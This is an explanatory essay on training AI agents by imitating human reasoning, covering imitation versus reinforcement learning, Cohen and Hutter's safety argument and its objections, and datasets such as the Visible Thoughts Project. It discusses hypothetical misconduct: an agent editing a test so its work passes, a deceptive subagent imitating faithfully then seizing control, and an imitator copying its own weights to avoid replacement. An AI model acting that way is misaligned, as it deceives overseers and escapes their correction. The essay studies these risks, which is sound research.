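# Imitative generalisation and story completion as ways to train AI agents on aligned human reasoning

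## Imitation, reward and the two kinds of proposal

Imitative generalisation and story completion are proposals for getting AI systems to reason as well-meaning people do. Developers often make an AI system more capable by scoring its results and reinforcing whatever scored well. Both proposals are motivated by the worry that such a system can find ways to score highly that nobody wanted. Developers would instead train the system to reproduce human reasoning, and accept whatever results that reasoning produces.

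Imitative generalisation, originally called "learning the prior", is a specific scheme with two steps. The first is to search for written guidance that people find plausible and that explains the available data. The second is to train a model to answer new questions as a person with that guidance would. Story completion is a description rather than the name of a single method. It covers proposals in which an agent's next thought and next action continue a text about a trustworthy character.

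### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run the network on a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it assigns more probability to the actual continuation. The result is a base model, which only predicts text.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give two examples of the abilities that predicting text well can require. A model can correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has some procedure for long multiplication. To plausibly continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he wants himself, it has to keep track of what David knows and wants. The paper compares the base model to an author, and uses "persona" for a character, with its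 traits and aims, that the model can write as. On this account, a chatbot is also such a character. Developers lay the conversation out as a script, and the model supplies the assistant's lines. The paper leaves open how much of a finished assistant's behaviour this explains.

Post-training follows pre-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides it into several techniques. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards outputs that developers want and penalises the others. Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer or an action. An AI agent is a model that developers have set up to pursue a user's goal over many steps by planning, reasoning and using tools such as a web browser.

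An older, more abstract definition of an agent fits language models well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent as something that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation. Its policy is a rule that turns the history so far into a probability for each possible next action. In the paper's terms, the agent is aligned when its behaviour accords with the user's intentions. For an agent that runs on a language model, the history is a text containing the instructions, the agent's earlier thoughts and whatever its tools returned, and the next action is more text, perhaps a command. The policy is therefore a text predictor. Story completion depends entirely on the fact that anything that changes which continuations are probable also changes what the agent does.

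### Imitation and reward

Imitation learning trains a model to give high probability to what a demonstrator did or wrote in each situation. The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss. For N examples, each with a situation h and the demonstrator's action a, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$$

where π_θ(a | h) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to action a in situation h. A model that found the person's action likely pays little, and one that gave it almost no probability pays a lot. Suppose that people in some situation choose each action a with frequency q(a). With enough examples the average loss there approaches

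$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi_\theta(a) = H(q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here H(q), the entropy, measures how varied people's behaviour is, and training cannot change it. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from theirs and is zero only when the two match exactly. The ideal imitator therefore copies the whole distribution of human behaviour, including rare choices and mistakes, rather than always doing what most people do.

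Pre-training uses this same loss, with whoever wrote the text as the demonstrator, and SFT uses it on a narrower set. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, computed the loss only on the response, not the question before it, which improved their results a good deal. Other kinds of system also learn by imitation, though few engineers describe them that way. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers.

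In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own actions, and training makes actions that lead to higher scores more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) compares the two objectives for a model that reasons. SFT maximises the log-probability of a human-written line of reasoning together with its answer. RL with automatic checks maximises the expected reward over responses that the model itself has sampled, so its objective does not include the human-written reasoning.

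In an invented example, an agent has to repair a faulty program, and an automatic test scores the repair out of ten. People given this task fix the fault 70% of the time (action A), which scores 6 on average because the fix is often incomplete. They work around the fault 29% of the time (action B), which scores 5. In the remaining 1% of cases, they edit the test so that anything passes (action C), which scores 10.

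A perfect imitator keeps the frequencies at 70%, 29% and 1%, with an average score of 5.75. An agent that maximises the score always picks C. We can illustrate how training leads to this with a crude stand-in for a real RL algorithm, which in each round multiplies each action's probability by its score and then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Rounds of training | A (fix the fault) | B (work around it) | C (edit the test) |
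|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 5 | 74% | 12% | 14% |
| 10 | 29% | 2% | 69% |
| 20 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |

In the fifth round, honest repairs are more common than at the start, so a developer who looked only at the most frequent action would mistakenly think the training was going well. The process also needs the initial 1%, because an action that never occurs never receives a score.

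In this example, the imitator edits the test as often as people do, so the chance that it does so at least once over a hundred independent tasks is about 63%. Its training puts no pressure on it to edit the test more often than people do.

Action C is a flaw only because the example defines it as one. Leike and colleagues describe two real kinds of surprise. In one, agents exploited a bug in their simulator. The other is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that changed the course of the game. Optimising a score can produce either kind, and a developer can't tell which from the score alone. An AI that imitated ordinary Go players would have played Move 37 about as rarely as they do.

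### What there is to imitate

"Imitating people" can refer to at least three different targets, and much of the disagreement over whether imitation is useful or safe depends on which target a proposal uses. Another invented example is a clerk who checks invoices for fraud.

A model can copy the clerk's answers, such as "pay" or "hold", as in most of Christiano's examples. But an answer shows little of the thinking that produced it. Leike and colleagues worry that demanding work relies on intuition and planning that barely show in a person's actions. Their example is an insight that comes from an analogy with a problem in another field, which would be hard to reconstruct from a record of what the person then did.

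So a model can also copy the clerk's written reasoning, which might be that the amount is just below the limit for a second signature and the supplier is new, so it is better to phone first. Leike and colleagues discuss this as imitating expert reasoning. The expert decides how fine the steps should be and can include thoughts that would normally go unspoken. In their example, an expert estimates how many pineapples there are in Denmark from the population, how many pineapples an average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples spend in storage. A model that had learned to break questions up this way could then run faster or in many copies, and developers could search its reasoning for inconsistencies and remove them. If the expert's reasoning was aligned with the user, they write, one could hope that the improved model would be too.

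The third target is the way the clerk extends what she knows to new cases. Suppose every fraudulent invoice in the records happened to use one typeface. A network trained on those records might learn to identify fraud by the typeface, which fits the data perfectly, and then fail on invoices from another country. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is later used. The clerk would think the typeface an unlikely cause of fraud even before looking at the records. Training on her past answers does not capture that judgement, because a sensible rule and the typeface rule give the same answers on those records. Her written reasons might capture some of it, for the kinds of invoice she has seen. Imitative generalisation tries to capture the judgement itself by having people rate how plausible a piece of guidance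 is and apply it to the new cases. A person therefore decides how old lessons carry over, and the network only has to copy the result.

### Two aims that pull apart

Plain imitation and story completion try to keep an agent near human ability. The idea is that an agent that does roughly what decent people would do, for roughly their reasons, is unlikely to do something catastrophic that no decent person would do. Story completion also involves choosing whom to imitate. A base model can continue a text as many different characters, most of whom would not make safe agents, and the framing or further training is supposed to make it continue as a trustworthy one.

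Imitative generalisation has the more ambitious aim of extending human judgement to questions that people cannot yet answer. A capable model may have learned patterns from more data than anyone could read. If people can check its answers only on questions they already understand, they have to trust that it generalises as they would wish on everything else. Imitative generalisation is meant to produce the answer that a person would give after absorbing all that data.

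It is hard to have both the reassurance of an agent that behaves like a person and abilities beyond those of people. An agent that does only what people do has little to offer on a question that no person can answer. If the guidance comes to contain things that nobody knew before, likeness to a human no longer provides reassurance. People must instead rely on their ability to judge the guidance, which is a much less familiar basis for trust. A method that holds an agent at human level also has to compete commercially with methods that do not.

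### The early verdict on imitation

That last point mattered a great deal to Leike and colleagues in 2018. They accepted that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should itself be aligned, but they had three reservations besides the worry about hidden thinking. First, demonstrations have to come from experts at the task, whereas people who cannot do the task can often still give feedback on it, so demonstrations may cost more. Second, the agent must keep up the quality of its behaviour in novel situations, and a learned reward function might generalise to these better than learned behaviour does. Third, even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source, and imitators that had beaten people had typically done so by carrying out human actions faster and with fewer slips.

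They concluded that imitation was unlikely to be competitive in the longer term, though it might serve as a stepping stone, with imitators working as research assistants on other approaches to alignment. They were slightly more favourable towards imitating expert reasoning, which they expected to be easier to interpret and trust than their own proposal. Their only doubt was whether it could compete on cost and performance. Their own proposal was to learn a reward function from users' feedback and then apply RL. It assumes that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. Where that assumption fails, the case against imitation is weaker. They had not tested their 2018 conclusions about imitation experimentally.

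Askell and colleagues supplied some measurements three years later. They took language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and compared imitation learning with preference modelling, in which a model sees a better and a worse text and learns to give the better one a higher score. The loss for each pair is

$$L_{PM} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{bad} - r_{good}}\right)$$

where r is the score. The imitators saw only the better text of each pair. To test them on a new pair, the researchers checked whether the imitator gave the better text a higher average log-probability per token, a token being a word or a piece of one.

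Preference modelling did far better than imitation on three datasets where quality comes in degrees, and its lead tended to grow with model size. These datasets covered summaries ranked by human workers, the most sensible continuation of an everyday event, and which of two scenarios is more pleasant. On six datasets with only right and wrong answers, including whether a program passes its tests and whether an action is morally acceptable, the two methods performed about equally. Askell and colleagues find this difference fairly intuitive. When quality comes in degrees, a model trained by imitation must either learn from only the very best examples, which leaves it little data, or learn to copy many mediocre ones.

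These results bear on the imitation of answers, but on little else in the two proposals. The models were tested on picking the better of several texts, which is the skill that preference modelling trains. The experiments did not involve agents acting over many steps, train models on human reasoning, or test how models would extend that reasoning to new cases. The programming experiment also suggests caution about learned scores. The researchers had models write 100 candidate programs for each task and used the preference model's score to choose among them. For some models, the chance that the top-ranked program was correct did not rise steadily with the number of candidates, which Askell and colleagues call a failure of robustness in preference modelling. A program that scores well but does not work looks like a minor version of action C.

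The same work includes something close to an early version of story completion. Two of the researchers wrote fourteen fictional conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before the user's request so that the model had a character to continue. Although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Larger models did better on a set of roughly two hundred comparisons that the researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Askell and colleagues still expected the method to have limits, because a prompt may only get a model to imitate some blend of its training data, including an honest-sounding manner unrelated to what the system can do. For example, an assistant might imply that it can book a flight when it cannot.

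Since then, developers have largely turned to reinforcement learning (RL). According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through RL to improve their reasoning. Imitation is still used beforehand: *Reasoning Pattern Matters* describes supervised fine-tuning on a small collection of human-written reasoning as the typical warm-up for RL.

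## The argument that a good imitator of humans is safe

Leike and colleagues thought an imitator's safety depended on the people it imitated. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system that learns to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction, even if it imitates ordinary people rather than people chosen for being aligned. Michael Cohen is a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter is at Google DeepMind. Their paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, but the manuscript was public by April 2024, when Grilo (2024) posted a link to it under the same title.

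The argument runs as follows:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, meaning enough control to leave everyone else defenceless.
2. Very few humans who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
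5. So it will probably not take control and let humanity die out.

Cohen and Hutter use this argument mainly to shift the burden of proof. Imitation training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from a human, which they regard as a safe goal. In their view, anyone who predicts a catastrophe should then have to show, step by step, how that training would go wrong.

The conclusion is narrow because an excellent imitator of humans may still embezzle money or lie to its user, as people do. The agent in the earlier invented example, which edits a test in 1% of cases, may also be an excellent imitator. The argument covers only systems that learn purely by imitation, whereas developers now usually add RL. Cohen and Hutter class RL agents, along with other systems that plan over the long term, as dangerous. They want regulators to restrict these systems and treat imitation learners differently.

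### Lack of means and lack of will

Premise 1 is true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to. One reason nobody has taken control of humanity is that nobody has been able to. Plenty of people have wanted more power than they got, and there is no record of anyone who could have had total control and turned it down. We can therefore only extrapolate what a person would do in that position, and a faithful imitator would do whatever that person would.

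A partial defence of this argument is that most people's desire for wealth and power fades long before world domination, and people usually gain power slowly, so a good imitator would do the same. This is probably true of most people, but it is much less clear that it is true of nearly everyone, and an AI that runs in many copies will sooner or later imitate the rare exceptions too.

Premise 2 is stronger, because extinction would kill the person's own family and friends, and even a tyrant usually wants people to rule. So the argument is fairly reassuring about extinction but much less so about tyranny. If the real reason for confidence is that a human-like system would be too weak to take over, the system will become less safe as its abilities grow.

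### Goals inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, which they rewrote as numbered steps because some of the originals were scattered over many pages or had gaps. One, from Gwern Branwen, concerns a model that continues a story about a superintelligent AI. Several others involve a "subagent", a part of the network that pursues its own goal.

The oldest, which they call the attention director argument, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Imitating a person means predicting what they would do. Predicting very well sometimes requires deciding what to attend to and think about, and whatever makes those decisions, the attention director, must be aiming at an accurate prediction. Most goals are easiest to reach with complete control over humanity and its resources. The attention director will recognise this and so take control.

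In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, "needs goals in order to decide how to think", and that these goals would lead to subgoals such as acquiring information and improving its own code. A network that learns to imitate humans from a fixed set of records does not rewrite its own code or look for data, so his argument applies to it only in part.

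Cohen and Hutter deny the last two steps. They note that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, while taking over the world helps most with long-term ones. Their main reply uses Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. To choose its actions, the subagent needs a model of their effects. A model in which the actions change only the computation under way is simpler than one in which they change a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers take great care to stop calculations from leaking out of the hardware, and the subagent would therefore have no reason to look for a leak.

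One objection is that a subagent that predicts people well must already know a great deal about Earth, including its computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model for choosing actions must also give the results of actions the subagent will not take. Connecting those hypothetical actions to one particular machine on Earth makes the model more complicated without making it more accurate.

This reply works well for a network that learns from fixed records, since its guesses never change the next record. It works less well for a system whose outputs feed back into its inputs, such as an agent that reads the results of its own commands. The agent's history does contain evidence that its outputs affect the world, and modelling those effects helps it predict what comes next.

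Yudkowsky's other objection, the rational subroutine argument, began as a tweet in 2023. He wrote that if a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning, then it contains that ability somewhere. In Cohen and Hutter's version, this ability then discovers that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and takes control. They point out that human planning is rather lazy, and that predicting it does not require the kind of planning that would use every resource in reach. They also compare the planning ability to a subroutine that takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Returning a plan for manufacturing computers does not manufacture any, because something still has to carry out the plan by, for example, sending emails and paying bills.

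They are right about the second step, but the tweet makes only the claim about ability, which the reply does not refute. Moreover, in an agent, software does send the emails. A pure imitator outputs plans as predictions of what the person would do, so how dangerous they are depends on the person's goals. Later training may direct the same ability toward other goals.

### An imitator that only pretends

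Cohen and Hutter adapted the deceptive alignment argument, the most elaborate of the six, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. Imitation training might produce a network that works out what a person would do and outputs that, or it might produce one containing a subagent with its own goal. This subagent understands that it is part of a program on Earth, that bad predictions during training will change its weights, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. It therefore imitates faithfully during training to preserve itself and its goal, and seizes control later. The two networks do equally well on the training data, so the loss can't be used to distinguish them.

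Cohen and Hutter point out that the original paper's examples come from RL, and that it claims only that deception might happen. They also doubt that the subagent would acquire the beliefs it needs. Training favours whatever helps with the current prediction, and believing that its world continues after the next weight update doesn't help a subagent make that prediction.

For language models, this part of the reply is weaker than it looks, because they can learn the relevant facts from their training text, which includes a good deal about how developers train and deploy language models. Still, learning these facts doesn't mean that a network uses them to choose its own outputs, and using them that way does little to improve its predictions.

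Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. The deceptive network must contain a part that actually predicts people, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output. "A rock could do that," they write. Training should therefore replace the subagent with a constant "yes", or reuse its weights to improve the predictions.

A toy calculation helps to show how strong this pressure is. Let p be the probability that the honest part gives to the person's actual action, r the probability that the subagent's own preferences would give it, and g the degree to which the subagent approves the honest part. The network as a whole gives the action the probability

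$$\pi = g\,p + (1-g)\,r, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where s is a number that the subagent's weights determine. Training changes s in proportion to the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log \pi)}{\partial s} = -\,g(1-g)\,\frac{p-r}{\pi}$$

The factor g(1 − g) is 0.25 when the subagent half approves (g = 0.5) and about 0.001 when g = 0.999. Training therefore pushes an undecided subagent strongly towards approval but barely changes one that already approves firmly. To remove a subagent that already approves firmly, developers would have to rely mostly on other pressures, such as a preference for simpler networks or competition for weights that also do useful work.

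Cohen and Hutter appeal to both of these. They concede that their case depends on how the network is built and is "not a knockdown argument". On their account, a deceptive imitator would be an odd but possible result of training.

### Simple explanations that are wrong

Occam's razor helped Cohen and Hutter against the attention director, but it can also favour a wrong explanation of human behaviour. Suppose that a learner gives each explanation a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits when someone writes it as a computer program. After n observations, the odds of a wrong explanation W against the true one T are

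$$\frac{P(W \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(T \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = 2^{\,\ell_T-\ell_W}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P_W(x_i)}{P_T(x_i)}$$

where P_W(x_i) is the probability that W gave to observation x_i, given the earlier ones, and P_T(x_i) is the same for T. If W is 20 bits shorter, it starts out about a million times as plausible. If each observation is 0.9 times as likely under W as under T, then 132 observations cancel that head start, and another 132 make W about a million times less plausible than T. But if the two explanations agree about every observation, no amount of data will separate them.

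In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger raised the worry that an AI trained to imitate human decisions might learn to plan in an unaligned way and seek dangerous things as means to its ends. He reasoned that a flexible model should learn something like the process that produces those decisions, including the planning, but will not get that process exactly right. In his example, a person plans over a limited period and the AI infers a planner with no time limit.

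Cohen and Hutter answer a slightly different version, the simplicity of optimality argument. According to this argument, "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". The imitator would therefore learn to act optimally in contexts where human actions looked optimal, and the optimal way to achieve almost anything would involve taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter reply that no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense, even in manufacturing ever smaller chips, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human behaviour from optimal behaviour. They add that a model of the whole dataset would be "curiously cumbersome" if it had people acting like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few.

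In terms of the formula, the reply works wherever a planner without limits would have behaved differently from the people in the data, which must be very often. For example, an agent with unlimited ambition would not spend the afternoon checking invoices and then go home. Krueger's own version is harder to dismiss, because the error can be smaller. If the inferred planner matches people in every recorded situation and goes wrong only when it meets an unprecedented opportunity, the data provide no evidence against it. A network might also learn to plan towards goals before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between. Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He allowed that an approximate imitation may be good enough, and that developers could prevent planning by restricting the kinds of model they use.

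The much stranger Cartesian demon argument comes from Christiano's 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The universal prior is a theoretical ideal of prediction that uses every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a very simple system that can produce complex outcomes.

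Intelligent beings might arise in such a universe and suspect that someone elsewhere is making predictions by weighing up programs like the one that generates their universe. They could broadcast sequences of data to try to match the ones that person is predicting. If the sequences matched, their universe would count as a good explanation of the data. They could then broadcast a deliberate mistake at a well-chosen moment. For an imitator of humans, the mistake would be an action no human would take, such as a step towards building an AI that serves the beings.

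Cohen and Hutter accept that this is coherent but not that it is plausible. The beings do not know which data to match, so they have to pick at random from worlds that are important and exploitable. A rival explanation, that the data come from a random world of this kind, fits the data equally well without the beings, so Cohen and Hutter think it must be simpler. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe something similar about our own lives.

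That comparison is less decisive than it sounds. "Important and exploitable" is a short phrase in English, but a program that had to spell it out might be very long, perhaps longer than the rules of a simple universe whose inhabitants eventually work it out for themselves. The time they take doesn't count against that universe, because the universal prior depends only on a program's length.

The same feature makes the threat to real systems look remote. A trained network does a limited amount of computation for each prediction, and it cannot simulate the history of a civilisation to predict the next word. The universal prior is also uncomputable, and *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that beings inside a program therefore could not use it, at least in a strict sense. A later post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives the argument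 some credence because the ideal predictor does not expect to be running on a computer, but still expresses many reservations. Christiano regards the argument as only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will actually build. Cohen and Hutter's practical conclusion seems right, even if their comparison of the two explanations does not settle the matter.

### Situations that the records do not contain

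Premise 4, that an advanced imitator imitates well, has a gap that more training on the same data cannot close. The training loss only measures how far the imitator is from people on average. Let d(h) be the share of the training data that situation h makes up, and let δ be the average divergence from human behaviour that remains after training. Divergence is never negative, so in any one situation

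$$D_{KL}(q_h \,\|\, \pi_h) \le \frac{\delta}{d(h)}$$

where q_h is how people behave in that situation and π_h is how the imitator behaves. Suppose that δ is 0.001, which would be excellent. In a situation that makes up a tenth of the data, the divergence is at most 0.01, and the imitation is nearly perfect. In one that makes up a millionth of the data, the bound is 1,000, which is loose enough to allow an imitator that almost never does what people do. A situation that never occurs in the data has no bound at all. Nobody has records of a person who could copy herself a million times or who had a realistic chance of seizing the world. In exactly the situations where a catastrophe is possible, premise 4 is a claim about how the imitator generalises.

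Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to generalise well, because a single consistent account of human behaviour is simpler than one with exceptions. This is reasonable, but they offer no experiment to support it, and a simple rule can still be the wrong one, as it was for the fraud detector that relied on a typeface.

In the comments on Krueger's post, a reader suggested a way to strengthen the premise. Developers would use a second system, a discriminator, that tries to tell the imitator's actions from the person's. If the imitator would take over the AI lab by force and the person never would, a discriminator should be able to notice. The reader conceded that developers would still need to argue that the discriminator works in new situations, and that it might detect subtler plans only if it could inspect the imitator's internal states. Krueger did not think it realistic to assume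 an ideal discriminator, because he was concerned with the systems people might actually build in the coming decades.

Another remedy is to keep the human available. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) studied an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can consult the demonstrator as it goes. They proved an upper limit on the probability of an event with the imitator acting, given that the event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. The requests for help quickly become rarer. This is a much firmer basis for safety than premise 4, but it applies to an imitator that asks when it is unsure, and nobody can yet run the exact method at a useful scale.

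An ordinary imitator has no such guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an advanced RL agent close to a predictive model of a trusted policy does not reliably control the agent. Cohen and Hutter can consistently think that an imitator is probably safe to run by itself but is a poor constraint on another agent.

### People are not always benign

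Even a perfect imitator may be dangerous if the people it imitates are dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues point out that people are themselves agents who sometimes deceive others and behave immorally to advance their own interests. They worry that AI systems with human-like agency could reproduce and amplify these tendencies.

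On their account, an AI that only imitates the human goals and ways of thinking in its pre-training text could still become more capable than any person, because it can communicate very quickly and run many instances of itself in parallel. Ordinary human moral flaws, or an ordinary instinct for self-preservation, could then be a serious danger.

An office worker who learns that her firm will replace her next month might look for allies, exaggerate how much the firm depends on her and quietly keep copies of some files. This behaviour is familiar, and it does limited damage when it comes from one employee. An imitator running the firm's computers might do the same things if it learned that the firm would replace it. Each step would be good imitation, but the files it copied might include its own weights.

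This weakens Cohen and Hutter's appeal to history, since a person who could run a million copies of herself would have capabilities nobody has ever had. It doesn't directly contradict them, because a system can lie to keep its job without aiming to kill everyone. Bengio and colleagues also mention the deceptive tendencies of modern frontier systems, but developers train those systems with RL as well as imitation, so this evidence can't show that imitation causes the deception.

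They propose a "Scientist AI", which would produce theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities, but would not pursue goals. They would train it to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. Given a conversation in which someone is about to lie, an imitator writes the lie, while a Scientist AI would estimate how likely the lie is and explain why.

A prediction can also affect the world, as when an election forecast influences the result. To avoid this, they suggest having the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. The system could also serve as a guardrail for other agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. This is still a research plan, so it does not yet offer a tested alternative to imitation.

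One natural answer to Bengio and colleagues is to imitate only honest and well-meaning people. That should help a great deal with common kinds of dishonesty. For example, if the demonstrators do not pad their invoices, a good imitator will not pad invoices in similar situations.

Observing a demonstrator's good behaviour does less to rule out rare misconduct. If she behaves well in n independent cases, the usual 95% upper bound on her rate of misconduct is about 3/n. After a thousand clean cases, the bound is still about three in a thousand. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean cases, and an agent running in many copies might make a million decisions in a day. The bound also applies only to situations like those observed.

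Self-preservation is harder still to select against, because decent people have it too. Developers could look for people who accept their own replacement gracefully, or write examples of such acceptance themselves, and hope the attitude carries over to an AI facing shutdown. Selection also comes late for a language model, which has already been pre-trained on the writing of all sorts of people.

Good behaviour also depends partly on circumstances. Colleagues notice misconduct, courts punish it, and the need for sleep limits what even an ambitious person can do. An imitator trained on the records of an honest clerk might learn either that she does not steal or that she does not steal while auditors are watching. If they were watching the whole time, the records fit both.

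## Collecting human reasoning and training an agent on it

Training an agent to imitate human reasoning requires records of that reasoning, which are scarce. Most writers present their conclusions and a tidy argument for them, but leave out their false starts and the options they rejected.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) offered to pay writers for such records in its Visible Thoughts Project. The writers would produce text adventures, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. At each step, they would write down what the dungeon master was thinking. MIRI chose this task because language models were already fairly good at it, and because an introspective author can often explain why the story should continue in a certain way.

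In MIRI's sample, the player's character hears a shout at a magical academy and asks a roommate, Lior, what it was. Before Lior answers, the dungeon master's thoughts establish that the shout came from Morven, an aggressive Fire mage who has just found a zombie, and that Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. Lior then hopes aloud that Morven isn't about to set the Academy on fire. MIRI required thoughts like these, which help to construct the text, rather than explanations added afterwards.

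MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten completed stories, and a further $1 million for anyone who showed they could produce a hundred more. A story would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and MIRI guessed that it would take a skilled author two months. Eliezer Yudkowsky or someone he appointed would decide whether a story was good enough.

The plan was to retrain a large language model such as GPT-3 to predict each thought from the story so far, and then the next passage from the story and the thought. MIRI wanted to know whether someone who read the thoughts could predict the story, and whether editing a thought would change the story in a controllable way. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that rely on human-like thoughts, but he wanted evidence on how feasible they were.

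MIRI later paid $10 a step and had reviewers give new writers rounds of feedback. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that it stopped recruiting in October 2023 and then closed the project. MIRI had hoped to get the dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but did neither. Machine learning had also changed, and data that would have been useful in 2022 were not necessarily useful two years later. The newsletter mentions no model trained on the stories, so the main lesson is how hard it is to collect such data, even with more than a million dollars on offer.

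### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, applied a similar idea to agents. They proposed training on recordings of people who think aloud while they act, such as narrated videos of computer games, but their experiments used simpler data, with thoughts generated from a program rather than collected from people. In a simulated grid world called BabyAI, an agent that sees only the squares in front of it has to follow instructions, such as fetching an object from behind a locked door. A hand-written program can solve every such task, and Hu and Clune translated its internal states into English thoughts, such as "open red door to explore". This gave them a million runs with a thought at every step.

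The agent has one network for thoughts and another for actions. For a run of T steps with instruction m, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\alpha \log \pi_u(th_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_{1:t-1}) - \log \pi_l(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, th_t)\Big]$$

where o₁:ₜ are the observations so far, thₜ and aₜ are the demonstrator's thought and action at step t, and π_u and π_l are the probabilities that the two networks give them. The number α sets how much the thoughts count, and Hu and Clune used 2.

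Their agent learned faster than one trained on actions alone and ended with a higher success rate. A third agent, with almost the same architecture but no training on thoughts, also did worse, so the extra parameters do not explain the difference. The lead over the agent trained on actions alone grew on tasks longer and more complicated than those in training.

This is limited evidence about human reasoning, partly because the thoughts were so accurate. The solver's internal state determined what it did next, so every thought in the data was the actual reason for the action, apart from some random noise that Hu and Clune added. A person who narrates a game may leave out the real reason or not know it.

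### Human-written and model-written reasoning

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on human-written reasoning with training it on another model's reasoning. Volunteers who had once competed in mathematics wrote out their thinking in detail on 50 hard problems from a mathematics forum. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, solved the same problems. The researchers then fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, separately on each set of solutions and tested both versions on 256 competition problems.

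| What the base model learned from | Accuracy of a single attempt | Accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 solutions by QwQ | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 50 human solutions, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| 50 human solutions, fourth version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version after a model edited it, first prompt | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Fourth version after a model edited it, second prompt | 10.0% | 15.6% |
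| No fine-tuning, 20 QwQ solutions in the prompt | 5.4% | 13.3% |

Training on the human solutions produced a model about as good as the base model with some of QwQ's solutions in its prompt. In a second version of the solutions, the volunteers marked false starts and new attempts, and in a third they added simple special cases. Du and colleagues had also noticed that people tended to solve a problem before writing it up, so conclusions came before the steps that led to them. The fourth version put the steps in the order someone might discover them, but it still did no better than the first.

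Du and colleagues also suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for a model to learn from so few examples. The editing results fit this, since having a model edit the solutions made them more uniform and helped somewhat. The base model may also have picked up QwQ's style easily because both models come from the same developer, though the researchers did not test this. They remain optimistic that carefully curated human reasoning could work, but a developer who wants a capable model quickly has little reason to wait for it.

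*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) also states that copying the reasoning of large RL-trained models is cheaper than RL and notably more effective for smaller models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a small model that copied a stronger one gained reasoning patterns that its base model lacked, whereas RL stayed within what the base model could already do. However, *RLKD* (2025) cites studies in which models trained by copying imitated their teacher rigidly.

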